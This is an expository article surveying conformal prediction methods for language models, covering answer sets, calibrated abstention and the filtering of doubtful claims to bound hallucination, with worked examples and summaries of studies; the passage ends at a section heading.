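# Conformal prediction against hallucination and overconfidence in language models

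## What conformal prediction promises, and why free text is difficult for it

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that limits how often a predictive model goes wrong. The user picks an error rate, say 10%, and the method uses examples with known answers to work out how cautious the output must be to keep the average error on new cases at or below that rate. It treats the model as a black box and assumes very little about the data. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed it from the late 1990s onwards. It is usually applied to problems with a fixed list of possible answers or a single number to predict. More recently, researchers have adapted it to language models in the hope of limiting hallucination and overconfidence.

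Hallucination is fluent, confident output that is false or unsupported. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from radiology, in which a model's X-ray report includes an edema (a build-up of fluid) that the patient does not have. A model is overconfident when its confidence, whether stated by the model or computed from its outputs, is higher than the rate at which it is right.

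Overconfidence undermines the obvious defence against hallucination, which is to trust a model only when its confidence is high. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, ran six open-weight models on eight datasets and found average confidence between 74% and 97%. The actual risk (one minus the accuracy measure for the task) ranged from 3% for extracting data into a fixed format to 80% for the open-ended factual questions in the NQ Open dataset. Overconfidence was worst where the models were most often wrong. The models were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The question-answering tasks also counted any answer that did not exactly match the reference as an error, so 80% probably overstates the share of false answers, but the risk still could not be inferred from the models' confidence.

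The level of a confidence score can be much too high or too low even when the score ranks answers usefully. One of Kotte's scores was the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the model's main answer. On NQ Open, this score was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Conformal prediction uses only the ranking and gets the level from labelled data.

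### The split conformal procedure

The most common version, split conformal prediction, requires a trained model, a calibration set of n held-out examples with known correct answers, and a score for candidate answers. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), a high score means that a candidate answer fits the prompt badly. One such score is one minus the model's probability for the answer. (Kotte gives high scores to reliable answers instead, but either direction works.) The procedure has four steps.

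1. Score the correct answer of each calibration example.
2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a target error rate α and take the k-th smallest score as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The half-brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new prompt, score every candidate answer and return all those at or below the threshold.

Conformal prediction outputs a set of answers and promises that the set contains the correct one with probability at least 1 − α. Statisticians call this probability "coverage".

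With n = 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, k = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the set includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives four options probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the user gets the first two. With only eight calibration examples, k would be 9, but there is no ninth score, so the method would have to return every candidate. A 10% error target needs at least nine calibration examples, and a 1% target needs at least 99.

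The proof's one real assumption is exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new case could change places in any way without changing their joint probability. Adding the unknown score of the new prompt's correct answer to the 99 calibration scores gives 100 scores. If no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It falls at or below the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. In general the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is rounded up. Ties can only raise this probability.

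Statisticians call the guarantee distribution-free because this argument doesn't depend on the shape of the data distribution. It doesn't depend on the quality of the model either, so a poor model still gets 90% coverage, but its prediction sets are large and uninformative.

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Questions from a new kind of user may not be exchangeable with the calibration examples, so the guarantee may not hold for them. Tuning the score on the calibration examples can also break the guarantee, because the score will then tend to fit those examples better than the new case, and the new case will rank too high.

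### Other kinds of error

Missing the correct answer is a yes-or-no error, but many errors come in degrees. A report might leave out a third of the relevant findings. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any bounded loss that never rises as the output becomes more cautious. Put the loss on a scale from 0 to 1, let a larger threshold λ mean more caution, and write L_n(λ) for the average loss on the calibration set. The rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

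(n/(n + 1)) · L_n(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α, provided that the most cautious setting always meets the target. The term 1/(n + 1) is the amount the new case would add to the average if it had the maximum loss of 1. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the condition becomes (total loss + 1)/100 ≤ 0.1, which allows up to nine calibration errors. This matches the 90th-score rule, since nine of the 99 scores lie above the 90th. With graded losses, the condition would also allow eighteen errors with a loss of 0.5 each.

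The proof compares the chosen λ with an ideal threshold, the smallest at which the average loss over the n calibration cases and the new case is at most α. Nobody can compute the ideal threshold, but the chosen λ is never smaller, because the rule assigns the new case the largest possible loss. Since loss never rises with λ, the loss at the chosen λ is no greater than at the ideal threshold. At the ideal threshold, exchangeability makes the new case's expected loss equal to the average over all n + 1 cases, which is at most α.

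If the loss can rise with λ, the middle step fails, and Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an example in which the expected loss is arbitrarily close to its maximum. They fix this by replacing each loss with the worst value it takes at any more cautious setting, which works well only when the loss is already nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces monotonicity with stability, roughly the requirement that leaving out one example hardly changes the resulting loss. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), a calibration set that is large relative to the number of candidate thresholds can also suffice. For monotone losses, *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that improves any valid rule while still assuming only that the data are exchangeable.

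*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) is an older alternative that doesn't need a monotone loss and can set several thresholds at once. The user lists candidate settings and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that it is unsafe, meaning that its true error rate is above α. Each hypothesis gets a p-value from the calibration data, which is small when the setting made fewer errors than an unsafe setting plausibly would. The user rejects the hypotheses with small enough p-values and keeps the corresponding settings.

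The more settings are tested, the more likely it is that a bad one passes by luck, so the procedure has to correct for their number. The user can divide the permitted failure probability δ among the settings, or fix an order in advance, usually from most to least cautious, then test each at the full δ and stop at the first that fails. Either way, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that passes has a true error rate of at most α, and the user may pick whichever discards the fewest answers. Sometimes no setting passes. The calibration examples must be independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

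### On average, with high probability, or for each prompt

These methods make different promises, and it is easy to take one for another.

Split conformal prediction and conformal risk control give a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over new prompts and calibration sets. A user has only one calibration set, and it may be an unlucky one. For independent data without ties, the true coverage of a threshold follows a Beta distribution. With n = 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, this distribution has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and about 46% of calibration sets would give coverage below 90%. With 999 examples, the standard deviation falls to about one point.

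Learn then Test gives a high-probability guarantee, meaning that all but a fraction δ of calibration sets lead to a threshold that meets the target. Split conformal prediction can give the same kind of guarantee if the user chooses a stricter threshold. For n = 99, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the threshold moves from the 90th score to the 94th, and the number of calibration errors allowed falls from nine to five.

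Neither guarantee applies to any particular prompt. If nine-tenths of the questions are easy and the sets cover 99% of them, coverage on the remaining tenth could be as low as 9% while overall coverage is still 90%. A user who asks only the hard questions would get very little assurance from the guarantee.

Coverage of 90% for each prompt separately would be far better, but no useful method can guarantee it for every data distribution. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues proves this for inputs that vary continuously, so that no single input has positive probability. For such inputs, a method with the per-input guarantee must include each possible answer, however absurd, with probability at least 1 − α. At 90% coverage, it is no more useful than a method that ignores the question and returns all possible answers 90% of the time and none the rest of the time. This is because a finite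 sample cannot rule out an exception at an input it does not contain, and the guarantee must hold even if there is one. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) credits Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) with an earlier version of the result, in which prediction intervals for numbers become infinitely long on average.

The theorem does not strictly apply to prompts, because they are strings of text, but setting a separate threshold for each prompt is still impractical. It would require calibration examples of that exact prompt, and most prompts are new. Users can instead get a guarantee for each of a few groups fixed in advance, such as medical and legal questions, by running the procedure separately within each group, using calibration examples from that group.

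### Why free text is harder

Step 4 of the split conformal procedure scores every candidate answer. Nobody can do this for free text, because a model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can produce about 10^54 different strings of ten tokens.

The procedure also assumes one correct answer per prompt, but a question in ordinary language can usually be answered in many acceptable wordings, and a small change of wording can make a right answer wrong. Quach and colleagues therefore replace "the correct answer" with a function that marks each output as acceptable or not. In their radiology task, the function compares the findings in a generated report with those of an expert. This judgment, whether made by a person or an automatic rule, is the correctness label, and every guarantee is relative to it. If the rule requires an exact match, as in Kotte's question-answering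 tasks, the guarantee limits failures to match. A false statement that the rule accepts does not count as an error.

Early work avoided these problems by choosing tasks with a finite list of outputs. According to an online *Survey of Conformal Predictions for LLMs*, Kumar and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply the method to language models answering multiple-choice questions. The answer options are the candidates, so split conformal prediction works unchanged.

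*Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger, 2023) applies conformal prediction to the next token. Many systems generate text by top-p sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. The paper tests whether a set with p = 0.9 contains the next word 90% of the time. On 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, models from OPT, an older open family, were overconfident, most of all when they looked most certain. The larger models were slightly more overconfident. Because neighbouring words are not exchangeable, the test was repeated with one token per sentence, and the results were similar.

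Large prediction sets are another problem at the token level. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Kotla and Kotla (2025) aimed for 90% coverage with the small model Gemma-2B and reached 91.2%, but their sets averaged 847 tokens. They cut the average to 4.3 tokens, with 89.7% coverage, by trimming the vocabulary and sharpening the probabilities. However, they used the calibration set to choose the amount of sharpening, which weakens the formal guarantee.

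Even a small, valid token set does not protect against hallucination. For the prompt "The capital of France is", Kotla and Kotla's set contained " Paris", " the", " a" and " located". All four are reasonable continuations, but three of them can lead into a false sentence as easily as a true one. The label is whichever token came next in a reference text, so coverage measures agreement with that text, one token at a time. Coverage can be much lower for a whole sentence. If twenty tokens each had 90% coverage and the misses were independent, the sets would contain all twenty only 12% of the time.

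A guarantee about truth has to apply to whole answers or whole statements, and researchers have found three ways to give one without listing every possible text. Quach and colleagues return a set of answers, sampling until it is likely to contain an acceptable one. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2024) withhold the answer when the model seems too unsure. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) delete the doubtful claims from a long response and keep the rest.

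## Returning a set of answers, or declining to answer

A model whose first answer is wrong may still answer correctly on a later try. Quach and colleagues therefore keep sampling and use labelled examples to decide when to stop, so that the resulting set contains at least one acceptable answer for all but a fraction ε of prompts.

### Growing a set of answers

Suppose each sample is right with a known probability of 0.4, independently of the others. Four samples are then all wrong 13% of the time (0.6⁴), and five are all wrong 7.8% of the time, so five samples are enough for ε = 10%.

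With a real model, nobody knows this probability, and it varies from question to question. A model that is right 80% of the time on half the questions and never right on the other half also averages 40%, but it would fail on at least half the questions however many samples were drawn. The stopping rule therefore has to depend on the samples themselves.

1. Sample an answer.
2. Discard it if its quality score is below a threshold λ₂. The score is the model's own probability for the answer, adjusted for length.
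3. Discard it if its wording overlaps with an answer already in the set by more than λ₁.
4. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop if the confidence of the whole set has reached λ₃.
5. If not, go back to step 1, up to a maximum of 20 samples.

The simplest measure of confidence in the set is the number of samples drawn so far. The alternatives are the highest quality score in the set and the sum of the scores.

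The three thresholds interact, so Quach and colleagues use Learn then Test to calibrate them jointly. For each candidate triple, they run the algorithm on the calibration prompts and count the misses, or sets with no acceptable answer. With 100 prompts, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, a triple passes with up to four misses, because a triple that fails 10% of the time would have four or fewer only 2.4% of the time. For five or fewer, the figure is 5.8%, which exceeds δ. To avoid testing thousands of triples, they use part of the calibration data to select and order the promising ones, then test those on the rest. From the triples that pass, they choose the one with the best mix of small sets and few wasted samples.

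The experiments covered three tasks, each with its own rule for what made an output acceptable. For chest X-rays, an automatic classifier had to assign the same 14 labels to the generated report as to the radiologist's. News summaries had to share enough wording with a human summary. LLaMA-13B's answers to general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA had to match a reference exactly, apart from articles, capitals and punctuation.

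Over 100 trials, the average failure rate was often close to the target and never exceeded it. On TriviaQA, averaged over the range of targets, sets were less than half as large when sampling stopped based on the model's probabilities rather than the number of samples. For the longer reports and summaries, counting samples gave sets of competitive size. The model's probabilities seem to be a weaker guide to whether a long text is correct, a problem that also affects abstention.

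### When no sample is right

The user still has to pick an answer. A set of five with one acceptable answer may contain four false ones, and nothing in the guarantee limits their number, so a set can expose the user to more hallucinations than a single answer would. This is tolerable when an expert can check the candidates, as a radiologist can with draft reports. It is much less useful to someone who asked because they didn't know. (Quach and colleagues also pick out individual sentences that are likely to be correct, a forerunner of claim filtering.)

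A set also fails if the model never samples a right answer. In that case no triple of thresholds passes for a strict ε, and the procedure returns nothing. In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) work out in advance which targets are out of reach. They draw a fixed number of samples for every calibration question and count the questions for which all samples are wrong, since even returning every sample would fail on those. If this happens on 14 of 99 calibration questions, conformal risk control cannot meet any target below (14 + 1)/100 = 15%.

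The paper's published boundary leaves out the "+ 1", so its rule may have no solution just above that boundary. With the roughly 2,000 calibration questions in the main experiments, the omission shifts the boundary by only 0.05 percentage points.

Li and colleagues tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six question-answering datasets, including medical and financial ones, with 20 samples per question. Coverage typically fell short for targets below the boundary and held for targets above it. Drawing more samples lowered the boundary, but by less and less. Changing the confidence score changed the size of the sets but had little effect on coverage, as the theory predicts.

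They also argue that a set is at least as useful as a single answer, since the user can always take the highest-scoring candidate. But the guarantee covers the set and not that candidate, so someone who wants one answer needs a different guarantee.

### Declining to answer

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) presents a method that gives the user either one answer or "I don't know". It builds on an earlier observation that a model tends to repeat the same answer when it is right and to vary its answers when it is guessing.

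Gemini Pro first gives its main answer with the randomness in sampling turned off, then generates ten more with it turned on. In a further prompt, the model is shown all eleven answers and asked how many of the ten mean the same as the main one. The score is the expected match count, which is the average of the possible replies weighted by the probability the model gives to each. If it gives probability 0.6 to "8" and 0.4 to "7", the score is 7.6. The system withholds the main answer if the score is below a threshold λ.

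Conformal risk control sets λ using a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. Raising λ can only turn answers into abstentions, so the loss never rises with λ, as the method requires. With a 5% target and 10 or 15 calibration examples, the system abstained on every question, because the rule needs at least 19 examples at that target. With 20 examples, it began to answer.

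The main test used Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles in which the model must work out when a person could have gone somewhere, given where they were at other times that day. The model's answers often ran to several sentences. With a 10% target and 3,200 calibration examples, the model answered 8.2% of all questions wrongly and abstained on 11.7% when the score was the expected match count. When the score was the log-probability of the main answer, it answered 8.4% wrongly but abstained on 21.9%. With a 5% target, it abstained on 33% using the match count and 61% using log-probability.

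On TriviaQA, where the answers are short, the match count led to more abstention than log-probability at a 10% target (65% against 54%) but much less at a 20% target (12% against 37%), with 800 calibration examples. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues nonetheless describe the two scores as performing similarly on this dataset.

A model can repeat the same mistake in every sample, and no threshold on agreement can catch such errors. They were common on TriviaQA. A simpler version of the score counts how many of the ten samples match the main answer. At the 10% target, with 300 or more calibration examples, this version abstained on every question, and so did an uncalibrated rule that only required the error on the calibration set to be at most 10%. So even if the model had answered only when all ten samples matched, it would have answered more than 10% of the calibration questions incorrectly.

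### Joint error and selective error

The guarantee limits joint error, the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, with abstentions counted as no error. A user who has received an answer will care more about selective error, the share of answered questions that receive a wrong answer. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues do not report selective error, but dividing their joint error by the share of questions answered gives the approximate values in the last column below.

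| Dataset and target | Score | Joint error | Abstention | Selective error (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Expected match count | 8.2% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Log-probability | 8.4% | 21.9% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 7.1% | 65.3% | 20.5% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Log-probability | 6.2% | 54.4% | 13.6% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Expected match count | 14.2% | 11.5% | 16.0% |
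| TriviaQA, 20% | Log-probability | 14.3% | 37.1% | 22.7% |

Every joint error is within its target, but four of the six selective errors exceed the target. In the third row, a user who was promised a 10% error rate would find about one answer in five wrong.

Without abstention, the model was wrong on roughly 20% of the TriviaQA test questions. In two of the four TriviaQA rows, the answers the system gave were about as unreliable as that, and joint error fell only because the system answered fewer questions. The test set had just 200 questions, so these figures are rough, and the scores may do better in general. But the guarantee doesn't rule out such a result. A system with a 20% error rate can reach a joint error of 10% by declining to answer half the questions at random, which leaves its selective error at 20%.

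### How much abstention is unavoidable

Suppose a model's base error μ, its error rate when it answers everything, is above the target α. Withholding an answer removes at most one error, so the system must withhold at least a fraction μ − α of its answers to bring joint error down to α.

For selective error, withholding an answer also shrinks the number of questions answered. If the system withholds a share a of all questions, and every withheld answer is wrong, the selective error is (μ − a)/(1 − a). Setting this to at most α gives

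a ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

Kotte proves this second bound for any selective method, no matter how good its score or how large its calibration set. For example, a 72-billion-parameter model that picks out names in news text with μ = 0.24 must abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs to keep selective error within α = 0.10. Keeping joint error within the same limit would require abstaining on at least 14%. On NQ Open, where the average base error is 80%, limiting selective error requires abstaining on at least 78% of inputs.

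With any real score, the model also withholds some right answers, so it abstains more often than it would with a perfect score. On Temporal Sequences, Gemini Pro was wrong on about 12.3% of the test questions when it answered nearly all of them. A perfect score would have met the 10% target with only 2.3% abstention, but the expected match count led to 11.7%. Comparing the errors before and after abstention suggests that about a third of the answers withheld using the match count were wrong, compared with fewer than a fifth using log-probability.

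### Methods that target selective error

Selective error is harder to control because it can rise as the threshold gets stricter. If two of ten answers are wrong and a stricter threshold withholds two right ones, selective error goes from 20% to 25%. Basic conformal risk control applies only to error measures that cannot rise in this way.

Kotte instead tests thresholds in a fixed order, as in Learn then Test, which keeps the selective error at the chosen threshold within the target with probability at least 90%. However, this procedure often finds no valid threshold. The most successful of three statistical tests certified a threshold for 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets from 5% to 20%. Many of the other combinations had a base error far above the target.

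Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also aim at selective error in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*. They argue that the useful quantity is the chance that an answer is right once the system has given one, because anyone can see whether it has answered. The user chooses what share of questions the model answers, and Bayes' rule gives a lower bound on the share of those answers that are right. For example, if a model would be right on 60% of questions, answers half of all questions, and gives three-quarters of its right answers, then 0.75 × 0.6/0.5 = 90% of the answers it gives are right.

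This method does not let the user set the error rate directly. Its proof also treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy, so the bound ignores sampling error. With 100 calibration questions and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is about five percentage points.

The score in this method measures how strongly the model layers thought to store facts alter the representation of the text as the answer forms. With Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, it ranked right answers above wrong ones 71% to 86% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 53% to 71% for a score based on token probabilities. On average, 75% of the answers the method gave were correct.

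Developers can also train a model to abstain. TruthRL, for example, gives the model a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared such training with a simple confidence threshold. They adjusted the threshold so that both approaches answered the same share of questions, because a model can look more truthful just by answering fewer.

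TruthRL had the lower selective error, mostly because training had improved its answers. It was hardly better at choosing which questions to decline. About 84% of the questions it declined were ones the original model would have got wrong, compared with 85% for a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, and 59% for a threshold on log-probability.

Zhang and colleagues then trained models for accuracy alone and added a threshold afterwards. At matched answer rates, the mean selective error was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other abstention-training methods. The error was lower than TruthRL's in 17 of 27 comparisons. These thresholds carry no conformal guarantee, but conformal methods calibrate thresholds of this kind. A model trained to abstain has no such threshold to adjust, and retraining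 TruthRL with different rewards barely changed how often it answered.

### What counts as correct

All these error rates depend on the correctness label, and a label that accepts wrong answers can invalidate the guarantee. If the label errs only by rejecting some right answers, the guarantee still holds for true correctness, but the system abstains more than it needs to or returns larger sets. Quach and colleagues prove this for their sets. Exact matching on TriviaQA comes close to never accepting a wrong answer. The overlap rule for news summaries does not, because a summary can share most of its wording with the reference and still get a name or a number wrong.

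Labeling wrong answers as correct can push the true error rate above the target. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked the labels by hand on 100 question-answer pairs from each dataset. For the long answers in Temporal Sequences, two rules based on shared words made 45 and 13 mistakes. They therefore had Gemini Pro rate the similarity between each answer and the reference, and counted ratings of 7 or more as matches, which reduced the mistakes to four.

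The bound should control the number of false matches, which are pairs that the rule accepts and a person rejects. With four false matches in 100, the conformal bound is (4 + 1)/101, or just under 5%. (The formula printed in the paper adds up all non-matches instead. This is probably a slip, because taken literally it would always select the laxest rule.) The true error rate may therefore be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one. For the expected match count, the joint error could then be up to 13.2% instead of 8.2%, and a guarantee of 10% becomes one of 15%.

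Gemini Pro also wrote the answers and counted the matches, so its mistakes as a judge may coincide with its mistakes as an answerer. A person would have to check a fresh sample of the answers that got through to find out how often this happens.

Even a reasonable label requires choosing how strict to be. Li and colleagues accepted an answer if its similarity to the reference was above a cut-off, and repeated their experiments with cut-offs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The lowest achievable error rate changed with the cut-off, although the models and questions were the same.

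## Deleting doubtful claims from a long response

A generated biography can contain twenty true statements and one false one. Withholding it would lose the true statements, and a second attempt might contain a different mistake. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead delete the claims that seem most likely to be false and keep the rest.

### Why a vaguer answer is a larger set

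Conformal prediction guarantees that a set contains the truth, but here the user gets a single text. Mohri and Hashimoto's central idea is that every text already corresponds to a set. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, which entails that he was born in Kentucky. A birth in Louisville would have entailed the same thing. The entailment set of a statement y contains every statement that entails it:

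E(y) = {y′ : y′ ⇒ y}

E(y) is the set of statements that entail the answer y. The truth, y*, belongs to this set exactly when it entails y, which means that y is correct. So 90% coverage for the set means 90% correctness for the text. Nobody has to list the set, which would be impossible for free text.

A less specific answer has a larger entailment set. More statements entail "born in the United States" than "born in Kentucky", and every statement entails a response that makes no claims. Conformal prediction is only needed to set how vague the answer must be. The simplest way to make a long response vaguer is to delete some of its claims.

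### From claims to a cutoff

1. Have a language model split each calibration response into separate claims, and have people label each claim true or false.
2. Sample five fresh responses to the same prompt, and score each claim by how many of them support it.
3. For each calibration response, find the lowest cutoff above which every claim is true. This is the score of its highest-scoring false claim.
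4. Take the conformal quantile of these cutoffs, just as the split conformal procedure does with scores.
5. Split and score a new response in the same way, delete every claim that does not score above this quantile, and have the model merge the rest into prose.

With probability at least 1 − α, the remaining claims are all true. This standard is hard to meet in a long response, because a single false claim violates it. Mohri and Hashimoto also give a version that allows a fixed share of false claims, but they found that it helped only a little.

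Suppose a model writes five claims about a little-known composer.

| Claim | Label | Samples that support it |
|---|---|---|
| She was Norwegian | True | 5 |
| She studied in Leipzig | True | 4 |
| She was born in Bergen | False | 3 |
| She wrote two string quartets | True | 2 |
| She died in 1931 | False | 1 |

The lowest safe cutoff for this response is 3, which removes both false claims. It also removes the true claim about the quartets, because any cutoff high enough to remove the false claim about the birthplace removes every claim ranked below it.

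In practice, the cutoff comes from other responses. With 25 calibration responses and α = 0.2, it is the 21st smallest of their cutoffs. If that is 4, the method also deletes the claim about Leipzig, and the user learns only that the composer was Norwegian. If it is 2, the false birthplace stays in, and this response is one of the errors that the 20% target allows.

*IntroConformal* (2026) includes a real example from a model that describes images. With a cutoff of 0.940, the filter removed two false claims about a photograph of a pizza, which scored 0.696 and 0.385. It also removed the true claim that there was a wine glass on the table, which scored 0.927. A cutoff of 0.9 would have kept the claim about the wine glass and still removed both false claims.

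### Results with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto tested their filter on GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed. On biographies from the FActScore dataset, only about 25–30% of the original responses were free of false claims. Filtering raised this share to 80% while keeping about half of the claims. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, correctness rose from 78% to 93% after the filter removed about a quarter of the claims. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it rose from 75% to 95%, and roughly the first 15 points of that gain required removing only about a tenth of the steps.

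These results rest on 50 prompts per dataset. The researchers labelled the claims themselves after finding extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd-workers. They split each dataset in half at random 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. Average correctness was very close to the target, but it varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of this variation comes from testing on only 25 responses, and some from calibrating on only 25. At an 80% target, the Beta distribution described earlier gives the true success rate a standard deviation of about 8 points when calibrating on 25 examples.

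### Empty answers count as correct

One of GPT-4's biographies was of Luis Guillermo Rivera, a Colombian high jumper. The filter deleted every claim, and the merged answer contained only a statement that the model was uncertain and a suggestion to try a search engine. Such an answer counts as correct because it contains no false claims, so a filter can meet any correctness target by deleting enough text.

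In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose three measures of what remains after doubtful claims are deleted. The first, the non-empty rate, is the share of responses with at least one claim left. The second is the share of those responses that contain no false claim. The third, sufficient correctness, is whether the remaining text has enough correct information to answer the question.

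They applied these measures to biographies, mathematics and Natural Questions, giving the models reference texts. At strict targets, many outputs were empty, and every scoring method discarded a large share of the true claims. Larger scoring models did not reliably help. The 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 did as well as the 32-billion-parameter version. On biographies, a 184-million-parameter model trained to judge whether one text entails another matched or beat the language models. By the paper's estimates, it needs about a thirtieth of the computation of gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized open model, to process the same amount of text.

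The problem persists with a newer generator. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) filtered answers from GPT-6 Luna, which could run up to three searches before answering. The table gives their results at a 95% target. The last column is calculated by adding the empty answers to the non-empty ones that passed.

| Dataset | Non-empty answers | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with every claim supported | All answers counted as correct (calculated) |
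|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% | 98% |
| Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% | 98% |
| TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% | 98% |

On Natural Questions, 65% of the unfiltered answers were fully supported. After filtering, only about 15% of the questions had a non-empty, fully supported answer.

Rehman and Yeh tested the method under harsh conditions. They had only 30 calibration questions per dataset, so a 95% target required the highest of the 30 cutoffs. One false claim with a high score could then set the cutoff for every later answer. The score was also crude, since it measured only how similar a claim was to the retrieved passages and how similar those passages were to the search query.

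### Better scores, or a weaker promise

With a better score, filtering removes fewer true claims at the same target. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, combined four scores: how often newly sampled responses repeat the claim, the model's stated confidence, the claim's position in the response, and the probability the model assigns to the claim being true when asked. They used one part of the data to learn the weights that kept the most claims after filtering, then calibrated on another part. On medical questions answered by GPT-3.5-Turbo, with α = 0.1, the average share of claims kept rose from 24% with the first score alone to 39% with the combination.

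That still deletes most of the text, so Cherian and colleagues also let the guaranteed confidence level vary. For each prompt, their method estimates the highest confidence level that would keep at least 70% of the claims, and reports that level with the answer. When they asked how often a shingles vaccine is required, a 90% guarantee meant deleting nearly everything, while a 63% guarantee kept almost the whole answer.

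The reported confidence levels ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed rates well. For example, about 70–80% of the answers with a reported level between 70% and 80% contained no unsubstantiated claim. This addresses overconfidence by giving the user a confidence level that can be trusted on average. But a level of 63% leaves a 37% chance that something in the vaccine advice is wrong, and the user can't tell which sentence it is. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* that such adjustable error rates are unsuitable for high-stakes uses that need a fixed guarantee.

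### Topics the model knows poorly

All the guarantees with a single cutoff are marginal, meaning they hold only on average, so good results on familiar topics can hide bad ones on obscure topics. Cherian and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-3.5-Turbo biographies of 8,516 people from Wikipedia, grouped by their page views in January 2023. Their scores tracked the truth less well here than on medical questions, so they counted a biography as acceptable if it had at most three false claims. Even by this looser standard, a single cutoff failed substantially more often on little-known people.

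Separate calibration for each group would fix this, given enough labelled examples. Cherian and colleagues instead fit one cutoff that depends on features of the prompt, including the groups it belongs to. They use quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile rather than an average. The target then holds within every listed group, even if the groups overlap. In the biography test, the error rate stayed close to the target at every level of popularity because the filter kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

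Sometimes nobody knows in advance which groups matter. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network that takes a numerical representation of the prompt's meaning and predicts how strict the cutoff should be. They rescale the claim scores by this prediction and calibrate a single cutoff on fresh data. The overall guarantee holds however bad the network is, but how close the method comes to the target on each topic depends on the network's predictions.

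The tests covered eight topics, with a target of 80% of responses containing no false claims. With one cutoff for all topics, the open model Gemma-3 12B met this standard in 88% of responses about films but only 65% of those about artworks. The adaptive method brought these figures to 80% and 81%. Averaged over the eight topics, the gap from the target fell from 6.45 to 0.85 percentage points for Gemma and from 3.60 to 0.87 for Mistral 7B. Calibrating separately for each topic narrowed the gaps further, to 0.50 and 0.33 points, but requires knowing the topic of each prompt.

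The adaptive method spread the errors more evenly but did not make the answers more informative. Like the single cutoff, it removed roughly 80–90% of the claims on most topics, including about 80% of the correct ones. Responses from Mistral 7B kept fewer than four claims on average.

Noh and colleagues try to improve both at once. In Mohri and Hashimoto's method, the highest-rated false claim in a calibration response determines its cutoff, regardless of the other scores. Noh and colleagues instead rank the claims and multiply their estimated probabilities of being true from the top down, stopping before the product falls below a threshold. The product takes into account the combined doubt about all the claims kept, which is appropriate when a single false claim makes the whole response count as wrong. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90, the running products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.91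 and 0.82, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps three claims.

The method gets its probabilities from several language models and calibrates within groups to correct the threshold for errors in those probabilities. In the experiments, it met the target and kept substantially more claims than either Mohri and Hashimoto's filter or Cherian and colleagues' filter.

### Claims that depend on one another

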